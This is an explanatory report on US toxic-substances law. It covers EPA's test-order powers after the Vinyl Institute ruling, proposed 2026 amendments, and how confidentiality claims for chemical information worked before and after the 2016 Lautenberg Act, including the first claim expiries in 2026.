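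| Screening before advanced tests | A search of existing literature and data | A search can replace screening tests, but this one had the same gaps |
| Reason for using an order | Orders are faster than rules or agreements | Enough |
| Exposure of birds to toxic amounts | Monitoring that found the chemical in water and soil | EPA did not have to prove a particular level of exposure |
| Costs and laboratories | Nothing | Not enough: EPA needed public evidence that it had considered both |

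EPA had most of the explanations that its order lacked. One of its officials told the court that toxicologists do not apply mammal results to birds because the animals' anatomy and physiology differ too much. Its lawyers explained that of three computer programs EPA had tried, one found no similar chemicals, another predicted harm only to aquatic species and the third dealt with cancer in humans. EPA would probably have won on those points if it had added a few paragraphs to the order. But the court found nothing about the availability of laboratories, even in EPA's internal files.

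The two points that EPA won matter more for its power to fill gaps. It won them by two votes to one, as Judge Walker did not join that part of the opinion. The majority accepted speed as a good enough reason for an order, given how far EPA had fallen behind on its evaluations. It also held that the Act makes companies responsible for developing data, and that requiring EPA to prove exposure first would reverse that burden. That holding applies to orders under section 4(a)(2). PFAS orders rest on the older grounds, so for those EPA must still make the findings that Congress wrote into the Act in 1976.

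The court also refused to consider a consultant's report that the Vinyl Institute submitted only after suing. The companies could have sent it to EPA in response to the order, and they had not asked for more time. The refusal limits how much a company can gain by holding evidence back until it sues.

The delay did more damage than the legal defeat. EPA was supposed to finish evaluating the chemical by June 2023. The court ruled more than a year later, and no valid order for the quail study was in place. A company that wants to put off an unwelcome result needs to prolong such a case more than it needs to win it.

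### Proposals to change section 4 again

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's 2026 draft would narrow some of these grounds. EPA can now require tests on a chemical made in large quantities if it reaches the environment in substantial amounts or if many people come into contact with it. The draft would require both. A solvent that thousands of workers breathe but that rarely leaves the factory would no longer qualify on this ground, and neither would a river pollutant that people hardly encounter. For such chemicals, EPA would need some evidence of risk before it could order tests, a requirement that critics of the 1976 Act complained about.

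Before ordering tests for a risk evaluation, EPA would also have to find that existing information is insufficient and that testing is necessary. The statement of need and the *Vinyl Institute* ruling already require much of this. Other agencies could no longer prompt an order by asking for data they need under their own laws. The draft would also exempt impurities and unintended byproducts that EPA has excused from reporting, and would require EPA to use relevant test guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

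The draft could help EPA by counting only information that meets the agency's standards of scientific quality when deciding whether there is a gap. Read literally, this would stop a company from avoiding testing by pointing to many poor studies. But a company could also sue, arguing that EPA had applied the new standards wrongly.

The draft's changes to section 5 may affect the incentive to test more than anything it does to section 4. Currently, if EPA lacks enough information to evaluate a new chemical, it must issue an order restricting it. Under the draft, EPA "may" issue an order or adopt a significant new use rule instead. A company could then hope to reach the market without data or restrictions, which would remove some of the pressure to test that has worked best. The Senate draft would also affect testing mainly through section 5.

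*House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026) reports testimony from the January hearing. Tracey Woodruff of the University of California, San Francisco, said that the draft would make it harder for EPA to get the data it needs. She also objected that EPA would have to favour data from companies over its own models and data on similar chemicals. This preference would give companies a reason to test, but mainly where they expected a reassuring result. Kimberly Wise White of the American Chemistry Council complained that EPA has ignored data that manufacturers provided on protective equipment and emission controls.

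EPA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, is examining a part of section 4 that dates from 1976. Its plan for fiscal 2027, published on 15 September 2026, includes completing its work on how far the Interagency Testing Committee updates its Priority Testing List and addresses the chemicals on it, the National Law Review reports. In 1990 GAO suspected that poor attendance by the committee's members was one reason it lacked the data it needed to make recommendations. The list is one of the few parts of section 4 that can force EPA to respond. EPA can ignore most gaps in its knowledge without explanation, but when the committee designates a chemical for testing, EPA has a deadline to act or publish its reasons for not acting. If the committee has stopped adding chemicals, EPA has had no such deadlines to meet, and the agencies on the committee could change that without waiting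 for Congress.

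## Confidentiality claims from 1976 to 2016

EPA can use test results and substantial-risk notices to warn workers, doctors and state officials only if it is free to share them. Before the Lautenberg Act rewrote section 14 in 2016, a company could usually stop EPA from sharing a submission by marking it confidential.

### How a claim worked

The original section 14(a) barred EPA from disclosing confidential business information to the public unless the agency determined that disclosure was necessary to protect health or the environment against an unreasonable risk. EPA could share the information with other federal agencies and its own contractors. An employee who wrongly released it faced criminal penalties.

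Companies could often claim confidentiality just by ticking a box, according to *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010). Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, was summarising a 1992 report that EPA had commissioned from the consultancy Hampshire Research Associates, which had access to the agency's internal records for 1979 to 1990. Companies paid no fee and faced no penalty for a false claim. But a company that forgot to mark something could lose the secret permanently, because EPA's rules on new-chemical notices let the agency publish unmarked information without telling the company again (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Even a scrupulous company therefore had reason to mark anything it was unsure about.

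EPA then had to protect the information unless it overturned the claim. For each claim they challenged, staff had to ask the company for its reasons, review them, and ask it to agree to release the information. If the company refused, staff had to persuade EPA's general counsel to deny the claim, notify the company by certified mail, and wait 30 days, during which the company could ask a court to block the release. The official in charge of challenges told GAO in 2005 that EPA challenged about 14 claims a year. Companies were then filing roughly 1,500 new-chemical notices a year, nearly all with at least one claim. At 14 challenges a year, EPA would have needed about a century to challenge one claim in each notice from a single year.

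Confidentiality claims never expired. Companies rarely had to give reasons for them in advance, and the main exceptions concerned chemical names. By 2012, EPA required companies to give reasons for some claims for names under sections 4 and 5 and in the production reports they filed every few years, according to *TSCA Protects Confidential Chemical Identities In Health and Safety Studies From Disclosure* (Duvall and Franz, 2012). Mark Duvall is a lawyer at Beveridge & Diamond, and Christina Franz worked for the American Chemistry Council.

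Having to justify confidentiality claims probably restrained companies. Until 1982, EPA required companies to give reasons for the claims they made in new-chemical notices, and they claimed the chemical's name as confidential in about 70% of notices from 1979 to 1982. EPA then dropped the requirement, and the share reached 92% by 1990. Companies were also learning over those years that EPA seldom challenged claims, so the rule change may explain only part of the rise.

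### Studies without names

Section 14(b) made an exception for health and safety studies. Section 14(a) did "not prohibit" EPA from disclosing studies on a chemical that a company had offered for sale, had to test under section 4, or had to notify EPA of under section 5. EPA still had to withhold data that revealed how a company made the chemical or the proportions of a mixture. The exception allowed EPA to release the studies but did not require it to.

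The exception did not mention the chemical's name. EPA's regulations treated the name as part of the study, yet for decades the agency accepted claims that the name was secret. Its rules on new chemicals let companies keep a name confidential if readers did not need it to interpret the study. Denison writes that EPA also routinely allowed companies to claim whole new-chemical notices as confidential, including any studies in them.

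Suppose the company whose additive caused cleft palates in rats had reported this in 2005 and claimed its own name and the additive's name as confidential. Anyone could have read how many pups were malformed at each dose. But a pregnant worker at a plastics factory could not have found out whether she handled the additive, a university toxicologist could not have bought it to repeat the experiment, and a state laboratory could not have tested a river for it.

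### Counting the claims

The most widely quoted figure on TSCA secrecy is that about 95% of new-chemical notices contained information claimed as confidential. GAO reported this EPA figure in 2005. It includes notices with any confidentiality claim, even one covering only the planned production volume, so it doesn't show how much companies hid or whether they were entitled to hide it. Some secrecy is also easiest to justify at the notice stage, because production has not started and competitors may not know that the chemical exists.

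Another measure of secrecy is the number of chemical names missing from the public version of EPA's Inventory. In 2009, the Environmental Working Group's (EWG) *Off the Books* used EPA data to show that the public could not identify about 17,000 of the more than 83,000 chemicals listed. EPA confirmed the total in 2010, when it said it could not publicly identify nearly 17,000 of more than 84,000. Of the 20,403 chemicals added since the first Inventory, companies had hidden the names of 13,596, or two-thirds.

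Secrecy was much less common for older chemicals. Companies had claimed confidentiality for only about 1,800 of the 60,000 or so names on the first Inventory, or 3%, according to EWG's *Off the Books II*, which updated the count in 2016. This is partly to be expected, since competitors already knew most of the old chemicals.

The Inventory count is a poor measure of exposure. EPA did not remove chemicals that companies had stopped making, so nobody could tell how many of the 17,000 were still in use, and the count includes harmless chemicals along with dangerous ones. EWG also overstated its case in 2009 when it wrote that the public had no access to "any information" about them. The public Inventory gave each one a generic name that roughly described what kind of chemical it was.

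EWG's figures on widely produced chemicals are better evidence of secrecy about substances that people encountered. The number of chemicals with secret names that a company made or imported at more than 25,000 pounds a year at a single site rose from 261 in 1990 to 1,105 by 2006. At least ten of those made in the largest amounts went into children's products. EPA released 530 of the names in July 2009, before EWG published its findings, and by 2012, 230 chemicals in this group still had secret names. EPA had changed its reporting rules by then, so the 2012 figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

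Hidden names matter most in section 8(e) notices, because these notices exist to warn of substantial risks. Several organisations have used different methods to measure how often names were hidden.

| Period | Source of the figure | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1985 | Hampshire Research Associates | Notices with any claim | 15–18% |
| 1990 | Hampshire Research Associates | Notices with any claim | 48% |
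| Fiscal 2006–2009 | EPA | Chemicals with a secret name | Over 40% |
| January–August 2009 | EWG | Studies with a secret name | Over half |
| October 2015–April 2016 | EWG | Notices with a secret name | Over half of more than 250 |

The first two rows include claims that left the chemical's name public. From 1979 to 1990, about 80% of the notices with claims kept the name confidential. If that share held in 1990, about 38% of all that year's notices did so. This is close to EPA's later figure, which Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, also reported. Most of the increase therefore seems to have happened in the 1980s. The 2009 figure is less certain, because EWG's press release *Thousands of Chemical Names and Ingredients Kept Under Wraps At EPA* gives the period as the first quarter of the year. But EWG reports that the Washington Post found much the same in the 65 notices filed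 in March 2009.

These figures don't show how many of the claims were unlawful. Many section 8(e) notices concern chemicals still in development, and the exception for health and safety studies generally did not cover chemicals not yet offered for sale.

The best evidence on whether these claims were valid comes from a trial that EPA began in 1990. EPA challenged every confidentiality claim in a batch of health and safety submissions, and the companies dropped or narrowed all of them. One company had claimed both its own name and the chemical's as confidential in a substantial-risk notice. Its explanation concerned publicity, not trade secrets. It said that the effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" until it had done more research.

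Nearly all of the companies that EPA challenged in the early 2000s also withdrew their claims, but EPA had picked claims it thought were inappropriate, so the result is weaker evidence about the thousands it did not challenge. The 1990 trial avoided this bias, though it covered only health data, which companies had the least right to withhold. A withdrawal also does not always mean the claim was wrong when the company made it. EPA's *Confidential Business Information under TSCA* notes that some information loses its commercial value over time.

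Denison also compares TSCA with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that factories release. In 1988 companies filed more than 70,000 forms for it and made only 23 trade-secret claims, or about 0.03%. The law behind the inventory required companies to justify their claims in advance and have a senior official certify them. It also penalized false claims and limited what companies could claim. These rules probably discouraged many baseless claims, but the comparison makes TSCA look worse than it was. The inventory covers chemicals that the government has already listed, and reporting the release of a well-known solvent gives away much less than revealing a new molecule.

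### Who could not see the information

State officials often had the most immediate use for the data because they run many inspections and plan for chemical accidents, but section 14 generally prevented EPA from showing them confidential information. Illinois regulators saw some of it in a study with EPA and chemical companies. According to GAO, they found the toxicity data useful for deciding which substances to include in emergency plans. They also identified possible violations, in which companies had given EPA information that they should have reported to the state but had not.

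EPA told GAO that states had not been very aggressive in asking for confidential data in recent years. Based on informal discussions with state officials, EPA believed that getting the data might no longer be a high priority for them, though it had not fully analysed the question. The lack of requests is weak evidence of indifference, because a state has little reason to keep asking for data it cannot normally have. The Environmental Defense Fund (2010) quoted an article in which Ginger Jordan-Hilliard, the public health coordinator for Maine's environmental department, called access to such data "a very basic right to know".

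EPA also could not share the data with foreign governments, which hampered joint work on computer models that predict toxicity from a chemical's structure. Section 14 gave a doctor treating an exposed patient no right to the chemical's name. EPA could release a name if it formally found this necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk, but that would have been of little use to a doctor who needed an answer the same day.

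The secrecy could persist even in a highly publicised emergency. After the BP oil spill in 2010, responders put hundreds of thousands of gallons of the dispersant Corexit into the Gulf of Mexico. Nalco, the manufacturer, had claimed the ingredients as confidential. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Outs 150 Chemicals Claiming Trade Secret Status Under TSCA* (2011) reports that when journalists and members of the public asked what was in Corexit, oil companies and federal agencies at first told them they had no right to know. EPA eventually decided in favour of disclosure.

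Outsiders often could not tell that information was missing. The Hampshire report found that EPA concealed which companies had made claims and what kinds of data the claims covered, so a researcher could not know whether EPA held a relevant study. This also protected companies that claimed everything as confidential from comparison with companies that claimed little.

### The case for secrecy

Companies had real reasons to want some chemical names kept secret. Duvall and Franz point out that a new chemical usually takes millions of dollars to develop and often cannot be patented. A competitor anywhere in the world can read a published file for free and copy the product without paying for the research. Small firms often innovate by combining existing chemicals in new ways, and they may also be unable to patent their work. As Dow Chemical told Congress in 1973, a secret cannot be restored once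 it gets out.

In 1980 a federal committee on toxic substances warned that competitors could learn from a chemical's name in a health study that a product had commercial value, or that a company used the chemical in a particular manufacturing process. The committee was especially concerned about catalysts and about intermediates, which are chemicals that a factory makes and uses up while making something else. Competitors may not be able to detect either in the finished product.

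EWG replies that rivals can identify most of what is in a product anyway with modern laboratory methods, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from people without a laboratory. This is a good argument about ingredients that remain in the product, but it does not work for the catalysts and intermediates. Consumers rarely encounter those chemicals, while the workers who make them do, so the case for secrecy is strongest for the chemicals whose names workers most need.

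Duvall and Franz also warn that disclosure would discourage the development of safer chemicals and push production to countries that protect names. Those effects are hard to test, because nobody sees the chemicals that companies decide not to develop. As a compromise, they propose that EPA require companies to justify their claims in advance and provide a generic name specific enough to show the chemical's general structure. A scientist could then compare the results with those for similar chemicals. But a generic name would not help a worker find out whether she handles the chemical, or let a laboratory measure it in her blood.

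This does not justify keeping every claim forever, and industry did not insist on it. Its representatives told GAO that companies could accept having to renew their claims after five years or more, and would not object to states seeing the data if the states protected it properly. GAO recommended both changes in 2005. EPA had considered similar measures in the 1990s and dropped most of them.

### EPA changes its policy in 2010

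In January 2010, a few weeks after EWG published its count, EPA announced that it expected to reject confidentiality claims for a chemical's name in a section 8(e) notice if the name was already on the public Inventory. Until then, a company could publicly sell a listed chemical while hiding that its notice was about the same chemical. This kept customers from connecting the product to the harm, which had commercial value mainly because they might otherwise stop buying.

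EPA went much further in May, when *Claims of Confidentiality of Certain Chemical Identities* (2010) announced that the agency would begin reviewing old and new claims for chemical names in all health and safety studies submitted under TSCA, and would generally deny them. It would make exceptions for names that explicitly described how a company made the chemical or revealed the proportions of a mixture. "Safflower oil, polymer with adipic acid, glycerol and phthalic anhydride" would qualify because it lists the ingredients that go into the reaction. "Formaldehyde" would not, because the name does not describe how the chemical is made, even though any chemist knows that it can be made from methanol.

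Some companies argued that any chemical's name discloses a process, since a skilled competitor can work out from the name how to make the chemical. EPA answered that the competitor would be relying on its own expertise, and that by this argument almost no name would be public.

Duvall and Franz objected to the policy on other grounds, arguing that section 14(b) allows EPA to release studies but never mentions chemical names, which section 14(a) continues to protect. They noted that under section 5 EPA must normally use a generic name when it announces a new chemical, and that EPA itself lets companies withhold financial statistics and product codes from studies, though section 14(b) has no exemption for them. EPA had also protected some names for nearly 30 years. Their point about section 5 is the strongest, because it would make little sense to hide a name in the announcement and release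 it in the study. But EPA has the better reading of section 14(b). Congress listed two kinds of data that EPA had to withhold from a study, and it would not have needed the list if section 14(a) still protected every trade secret in the study.

In 2010 EPA also asked the main trade associations to give up outdated claims voluntarily and to make fewer in future. The Environmental Defense Fund noted that one early action under the new policy covered the names of 14 chemicals, as many claims as EPA used to challenge in a year. In June 2011 the agency released 150 more names. By 2014 EPA reported that since 2009 it had moved 643 names to the public Inventory and reviewed more than 24,000 cases, leaving 565 of 22,483 to review.

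This was far more than EPA had done in the previous three decades, but 643 names are less than 4% of the 17,000 that were secret at the start. Companies meanwhile kept adding secret names, and EWG counted about 17,500 in 2016. The large number of cases reviewed may also be misleading, since EPA did not say how many of them concerned names.

The policy only stated how EPA expected to decide individual claims, and a company could challenge each decision in court. EPA also planned to amend its new-chemical rules, which still let companies withhold a chemical's name if readers did not need it. According to EWG, the White House budget office took 619 days to review the proposal, and EWG filed a records request to find out why. Earthjustice (2012) had written to the office in support of EPA's efforts, and the American Chemistry Council had sent a paper opposing them. EWG wrote that by 2016 EPA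 still had no general policy of publishing the names of chemicals in health and safety studies.

In February 2016 a company told EPA that a chemical had reduced fertility in rats, damaged their lungs and other organs, and killed half the animals at one of the doses. The published notice named neither the company nor the chemical. It gave the chemical's number on the confidential Inventory, which means the chemical had already gone into production. EPA had said in 2010 that it expected to release the chemical's name in cases like this, unless the name revealed how the company made the chemical or the make-up of a mixture.

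## How the 2016 reform limits confidentiality claims

Four months after EPA received that notice, the Lautenberg Act rewrote section 14. EPA still may not publish a company's trade secrets or confidential commercial information, but a company can no longer keep that protection indefinitely just by claiming it. The company must justify most claims when it makes them, EPA must review many of them, and most expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

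### From the claim to the decision

A company must claim confidentiality when it submits the information. It has to state that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and that competitors could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering the product. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims* notes that the company must make the same four statements again to renew a claim. A company official certifies that the statements are true, and lying to a federal agency is a crime.

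The requirement to show substantial harm is stricter than the general law on government records. In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that agencies can withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy, even if disclosure would do no substantial harm. TSCA's harm requirement is in the text of section 14, so the ruling did not change it.

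The company must then substantiate the claim by answering written questions, for example about the harm it expects from disclosure. Since March 2017, EPA has required the answers together with the submission. Companies that had filed claims in the nine months before that had until 18 September 2017 to send their answers.

Congress exempted seven kinds of information from substantiation. According to EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration*, these are:

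- specific manufacturing processes
- marketing and sales information
- the identity of suppliers and customers
- the full composition of mixtures
- specific uses of a chemical
- specific production or import volumes
- the name of a new chemical that nobody has yet offered for sale

A company must still assert these claims and certify its statement, but EPA does not have to review them routinely and they do not expire. Most of this information reveals little about what a chemical does to people, though its uses and customers would show an outsider who is exposed.

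A company that wants to hide a chemical's name must supply a generic name. This name must describe the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable and hide only the features that matter commercially, much as Duvall and Franz proposed in 2012.

EPA has 90 days to decide whether to approve a confidentiality claim. According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, it must review every claim to keep the name of a chemical on the market confidential, and a representative sample of at least 25% of the other claims that need substantiation. If EPA denies a claim, even in part, it must explain why in writing, and the company can sue in a federal district court. EPA generally has to wait 30 days after notifying the company before it publishes the information. If EPA misses the 90-day deadline, the claim stands, because the Act does not treat a late decision as a denial.

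When EPA approves a claim to keep a chemical's name confidential, it assigns the chemical a unique identifier and puts it on the public versions of other filings about the same chemical, unless this would reveal the name. Before 2016, a reader with two notices about liver damage that withheld the chemical's name often could not tell whether they concerned the same substance. With the identifier, a toxicologist can combine the evidence without knowing what the chemical is.

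### What stays open, and who can see the rest

Congress kept the exception for health and safety studies in almost the same words, so EPA may still release a study but does not have to. The new text specifies that EPA must withhold formulas and molecular structures from a study if they disclose a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. This wording strengthens EPA's 2010 reading of the exception.

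Companies also cannot keep confidential general descriptions of how a chemical is made and used, or total production figures. EPA can give a total as a range if the exact figure would reveal one company's output. If EPA bans or phases out a chemical, it presumes, with some exceptions, that information about that chemical is no longer confidential.

The Act now also gives several groups access to information that EPA keeps from the public. States, local governments and tribes can request it in writing to administer or enforce a law, provided they have an agreement with EPA to protect it. Doctors and nurses treating a patient, and health or environmental professionals who work for a government agency, can get it by explaining why they need it and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, doctors, nurses, poison control centres and first responders such as firefighters can get it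 first and complete any paperwork later. EPA must still disclose information to protect people from an unreasonable risk, and it may no longer consider cost in that decision.

In the earlier example, a notice hid the names of both the company and the additive. Under the reform, the state laboratory that wanted to test a river can obtain the additive's name if the state has an agreement with EPA. The pregnant worker cannot, although her doctor can ask for it. The university toxicologist who wanted to repeat the experiment has no right to the name, even though independent scientists are among the people most likely to find a mistake in a company's study.

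### Reverse engineering, the 2019 ruling and the 2023 rule

The Lautenberg Act also made EPA find out which chemicals on its Inventory were still in use. Companies reported these "active" chemicals in 2017 and 2018, and a company that wanted an active chemical's name to stay secret had to claim confidentiality again. EPA's 2017 rule on these reports listed the questions such a company had to answer, but left out a proposed question about reverse engineering.

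The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and in April 2019 the D.C. Circuit held in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* that the omission was arbitrary, because the Act makes resistance to reverse engineering one of the four conditions for a claim. The court sent the rule back to EPA but left it in force. It rejected the group's other arguments, including that the rule let any company that made or processed a chemical keep the name secret, even if another company had made the original claim.

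Weak confidentiality claims are easiest to expose on the question of reverse engineering. A company that sells an additive in pure form to hundreds of factories will struggle to maintain that no rival could analyse a sample, while a company whose catalyst never leaves the plant can easily do so. Claims about chemicals that many people encounter are therefore the hardest to defend on this point. Claims about catalysts and intermediates, which have the best case for secrecy, are much easier to defend.

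EPA finalised another rule in February 2020, which included questions on reverse engineering and a plan for reviewing claims that the names of active chemicals are confidential. In June 2023 it combined most of its procedures for confidentiality claims in a single rule, which took effect that August. Companies have to file claims electronically, answer standard questions and supply a public version of each document with only the confidential parts removed. If something is missing, EPA generally gives the company ten business days to correct it.

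The 2023 rule also specified that internal product codes and the submitting company's name are not part of a health and safety study, so a company can claim them as confidential even when the study itself is public. The rule made companies responsible for keeping their contact details current in EPA's electronic filing system, because EPA sends its notices there. This duty became more important when the first claims came up for expiry.

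### What EPA's reviews have found

EPA publishes running totals of its reviews. A "case" is a filing with claims that EPA must review, or one chemical within such a filing, so a case may contain several claims. The National Law Review reproduced an early set of totals, and EPA had published a larger set by January 2021. The table's other two rows come from versions of the same EPA page, one from April 2025 and one last updated that August.

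| Totals | Fully approved | Fully denied | Approved in part | All decisions | Share fully approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 523 | 15 | 34 | 572 | 91% |
| By January 2021 | 882 | 602 | 97 | 1,581 | 56% |
| April 2025 version | 6,333 | 2,846 | 1,050 | 10,229 | 62% |
| August 2025 version | 6,483 | 3,042 | 1,168 | 10,693 | 61% |

For ten of the 15 early denials, the time to appeal had not yet run out. In August 2021, EPA began counting each chemical in a combined filing as a separate case, so the second and third rows are not strictly comparable.

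EPA has made well over a thousand decisions a year on confidentiality claims since the 2016 reform, compared with about 14 challenges a year before it. In about 39% of the decisions up to 2025, EPA denied all or part of the claim, and in another 573 cases the company withdrew its claims before EPA decided. Companies evidently still claim a good deal that they are not entitled to, even though a company official has to certify each claim.

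EPA nevertheless approves claims much more often than its 1990 trial, in which no claim survived intact, would suggest. This is partly because EPA now has to review ordinary claims about chemical names as well as the most doubtful ones. Having to justify claims in advance has probably also discouraged some of the worst. EPA may also be more lenient, but the totals do not show whether it is, because they count names withheld from toxicity studies together with names withheld from routine production reports. Someone could work this out from the spreadsheet EPA publishes, which gives a short reason for each decision.

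The most recent decisions look stricter. EPA added 464 decisions to its totals between April and August 2025 and fully approved only 150 of them, or 32%. A single batch of similar filings could explain this, so it is too early to call it a trend.

EPA's figures for unfinished cases do not add up in the August 2025 version. EPA lists 25,027 cases received by 1 April 2025 and 17,507 finished, either because it made a decision or because none was needed. That should leave 7,520 under review, but EPA lists 17,364. Since 17,364 is close to the number of finished cases, someone may have entered it in the wrong row.

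Either way, the backlog is large. It includes names from the Inventory reports, which had a separate deadline of February 2024. EPA used its right to extend this to February 2026. In 2024 it completed initial reviews for 1,395 of these names, but because of faults in its computer systems, it sent companies only 254 of 520 final decisions. In May 2026 the Inventory still lacked expiry dates for some secret names. A name gets an expiry date only after EPA approves the claim, so some reviews were probably unfinished three months after the extended deadline.

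### How much secrecy remains, and what checking it costs

The clearest sign that confidentiality claims have narrowed is in the Inventory. In February 2019 EPA reported that 40,655 of the 86,228 chemicals listed were active, and that 7,757 of the active ones, or 19%, had secret names. Before the reform, companies had kept about 17,000 names secret. Some companies had no doubt dropped old claims, but the 2019 figure also left out inactive chemicals, whose names could stay secret without anyone having to justify them.

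Companies can still withhold most other commercial details, such as their customers, exact output and the specific uses of their chemicals, without giving reasons or facing a time limit. The share of new-chemical notices with at least one confidentiality claim might well still be about 95%. The reform concentrated on chemical names, which is probably where a regulator with limited staff should start, because almost nobody outside EPA can use the other information without the name.

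EPA does not publish what the reviews cost. It received about 2,850 cases a year, so if each took one person two days on average, which is a guess, the work would occupy about 26 people full-time, compared with the two or so who process substantial-risk notices. Even at half a day per case, EPA would need six or seven. The agency's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut its TSCA staff by 61.2 full-time equivalents, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Section 14 reviews also depend partly on company fees, so a lapse in EPA's fee authority would affect them.

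Much of this cost comes from checking claims that turn out to be valid. Charging companies for each claim, or penalising those whose claims EPA keeps rejecting, would lower the cost by discouraging weak claims. Congress did neither, although certification gives some protection against outright lies. Beveridge & Diamond's June 2026 survey of TSCA bills, including the House and Senate drafts, mentions no change to section 14.

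### The first claims expire

The ten-year limit began to take effect on 22 June 2026, a decade after Obama signed the Act. EPA's Federal Register notice of 6 January, *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), explains the procedure. EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires. To keep the information secret, the company must request an extension at least 30 days before the expiry date and show why the information still needs protection. EPA then has until the expiry date to decide, and it can extend the claim for up to ten more years. The Act does not limit the number of renewals.

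EPA has as little as 30 days to judge a renewal, a third of the time it has for a new claim. It must also review every renewal request, not just a 25% sample, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a presentation for companies. In January the online form for requests did not yet exist. The law firm Steptoe (2026) reported that EPA officials described themselves as "scrambling" to prepare it, and that EPA expected expiries to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027.

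EPA published its first list of expiring confidentiality claims on 23 April. It had 294 entries expiring between 22 June and 1 August, according to *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. National Law Review's *Are Your TSCA Confidentiality Claims Expiring Soon* (2026) gives the total as 293, expiring by 31 July. The entries included new-chemical notices, production reports and substantial-risk notices. Each entry showed EPA's case number, the type of filing and the expiry date, but not the company, so companies had to search their own records for matching numbers.

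By 29 May EPA had also posted lists of companies and of secret chemical names with expiring claims, and it planned to update all the lists monthly. The lists of filings still do not show who submitted each filing. An outsider can therefore learn that a company has some claim about to expire, and that a claim in some substantial-risk notice is about to expire, but cannot connect the two.

Companies' worries were mostly practical. They told EPA that they did not know how it would notify them and that the people who made the original claims had often left. They wanted EPA to confirm that it had the right contacts, group claims by chemical, and give them enough time to prepare. EPA does send notices directly through its electronic filing system, but a company that has merged or lost access to its account may never see one, which leaves the public lists as its only warning.

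If a company misses its deadline after proper notice, EPA may publish the information without further notice. If EPA fails to give notice, or does not finish reviewing a request in time, the information stays secret until it does. EPA (2026) promised in January that it would release nothing before companies had a chance to ask for an extension. The rule is fair to companies, which should not lose a trade secret because an official was slow. But the public has to wait longer for information whenever EPA falls behind, and a company that meets its deadlines may keep information secret well past ten years on a weak claim that EPA never approved.

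EPA also lets companies reuse old justifications when they renew confidentiality claims. For information other than a chemical's name, a company can ask EPA to rely on the justification from the original filing. For a name, it can refer EPA to one in an earlier submission. But under the Act, a company must show that it still needs secrecy, and a justification written in 2017 gives little evidence about the market in 2026. Beveridge & Diamond advised companies against simply reusing old justifications, and expected EPA to examine renewals more closely than some original claims. A company also cannot use a renewal to add claims or revive ones that EPA has denied.

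### A substantial-risk notice from August 2016

Suppose a company that sells a plastics additive sends EPA a substantial-risk notice on 15 August 2016 about a study in which the additive damaged rats' livers. The company claims its own name, the additive's name, its customers and its annual output as confidential. The additive's chemical name lists the ingredients that react to form it, so the name reveals the process and falls outside the exception for health and safety studies.

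EPA can publish the liver results immediately. The company supplies a generic name for the additive, and an official certifies the four-part statement. Because the company filed before March 2017, it has until 18 September 2017 to send its reasons for hiding the two names. It gives no reasons for hiding its customers or output, because both are exempt. EPA must decide on the additive's name within 90 days, by 13 November 2016, ten months before the company's reasons are due. Suppose EPA eventually approves the claims for both names.

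The confidentiality claims for the two names last ten years but expire on different dates. EPA counts from the day the company filed for most information, but for a chemical's name it counts from the first approved claim that any company filed after the Act took effect. In this case, another manufacturer had claimed the same chemical name in a production report on 5 July 2016, and EPA approved that claim.

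| Step | Company's own name | Additive's name |
|---|---|---|
| Filing that starts the ten years | 15 August 2016 | 5 July 2016 |
| Last day for EPA's warning | 16 June 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
| Last day to request an extension | 16 July 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
| Claim expires and EPA's decision is due | 15 August 2026 | 5 July 2026 |

If the company looks only at the date on its own notice, it will prepare both requests for mid-July, 41 days too late for the additive's name. The other manufacturer might still protect the name by asking for an extension in time. Any company with an interest in keeping a chemical's name secret may ask, including importers and factories that only use the chemical, according to Arnold & Porter's *You Snooze, You Might Lose* (2026). If nobody asks in time, EPA moves the name to the public Inventory, and no company can claim it as confidential again.

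If a company does not ask in time to extend its claim, the chemical's name becomes public after ten years. Competitors would then know the ingredients, as would any worker who knows what her factory buys. The company's customers and output remain confidential for as long as that information qualifies. If the company asks in time and EPA refuses, EPA must give its reasons and wait 30 days before publishing the name, and the company can go to court. If EPA has not decided by the expiry date, the name stays off the public list.

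### Disputes and results so far

The main court dispute in 2026 was over access to confidential information for a lawsuit. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Zeldin*, which began in 2020, environmental groups accuse EPA of withholding information about new chemicals that the Act requires it to make public. In December 2025 the federal district court in Washington ordered EPA to give the groups about 84 complete new-chemical notices as evidence, under a protective order that limits who can see them and how they may use them.

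EPA missed the 23 March 2026 deadline. Ten days earlier, the chemical maker Arkema had sued to stop EPA from handing over the company's notices. According to Steptoe, Arkema argues that the order is too broad, that it does not protect the information well enough, and that the part of section 14 permitting disclosure under court orders does not authorise it. The same judge has both cases. The court moved the deadline to 24 July, and in June Beveridge & Diamond expected a further delay.

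Arkema's first two objections concern the terms of this order, which the judge could adjust. The third could matter much more. If a court cannot order EPA to hand over confidential notices even under a protective order, outsiders will find it very hard to prove that EPA has been approving unjustified claims, because the evidence is in the notices.

As of December 2026, EPA does not appear to have published how many companies asked to renew their claims, how many requests it refused, or what information it has released. It is therefore too early to say whether expiry is making much information public. A high renewal rate would be ambiguous, because renewal requires only a short form and a company has reason to file it whether its secret is valuable or merely embarrassing. The share of requests that EPA refuses after reading them would be the most informative figure.

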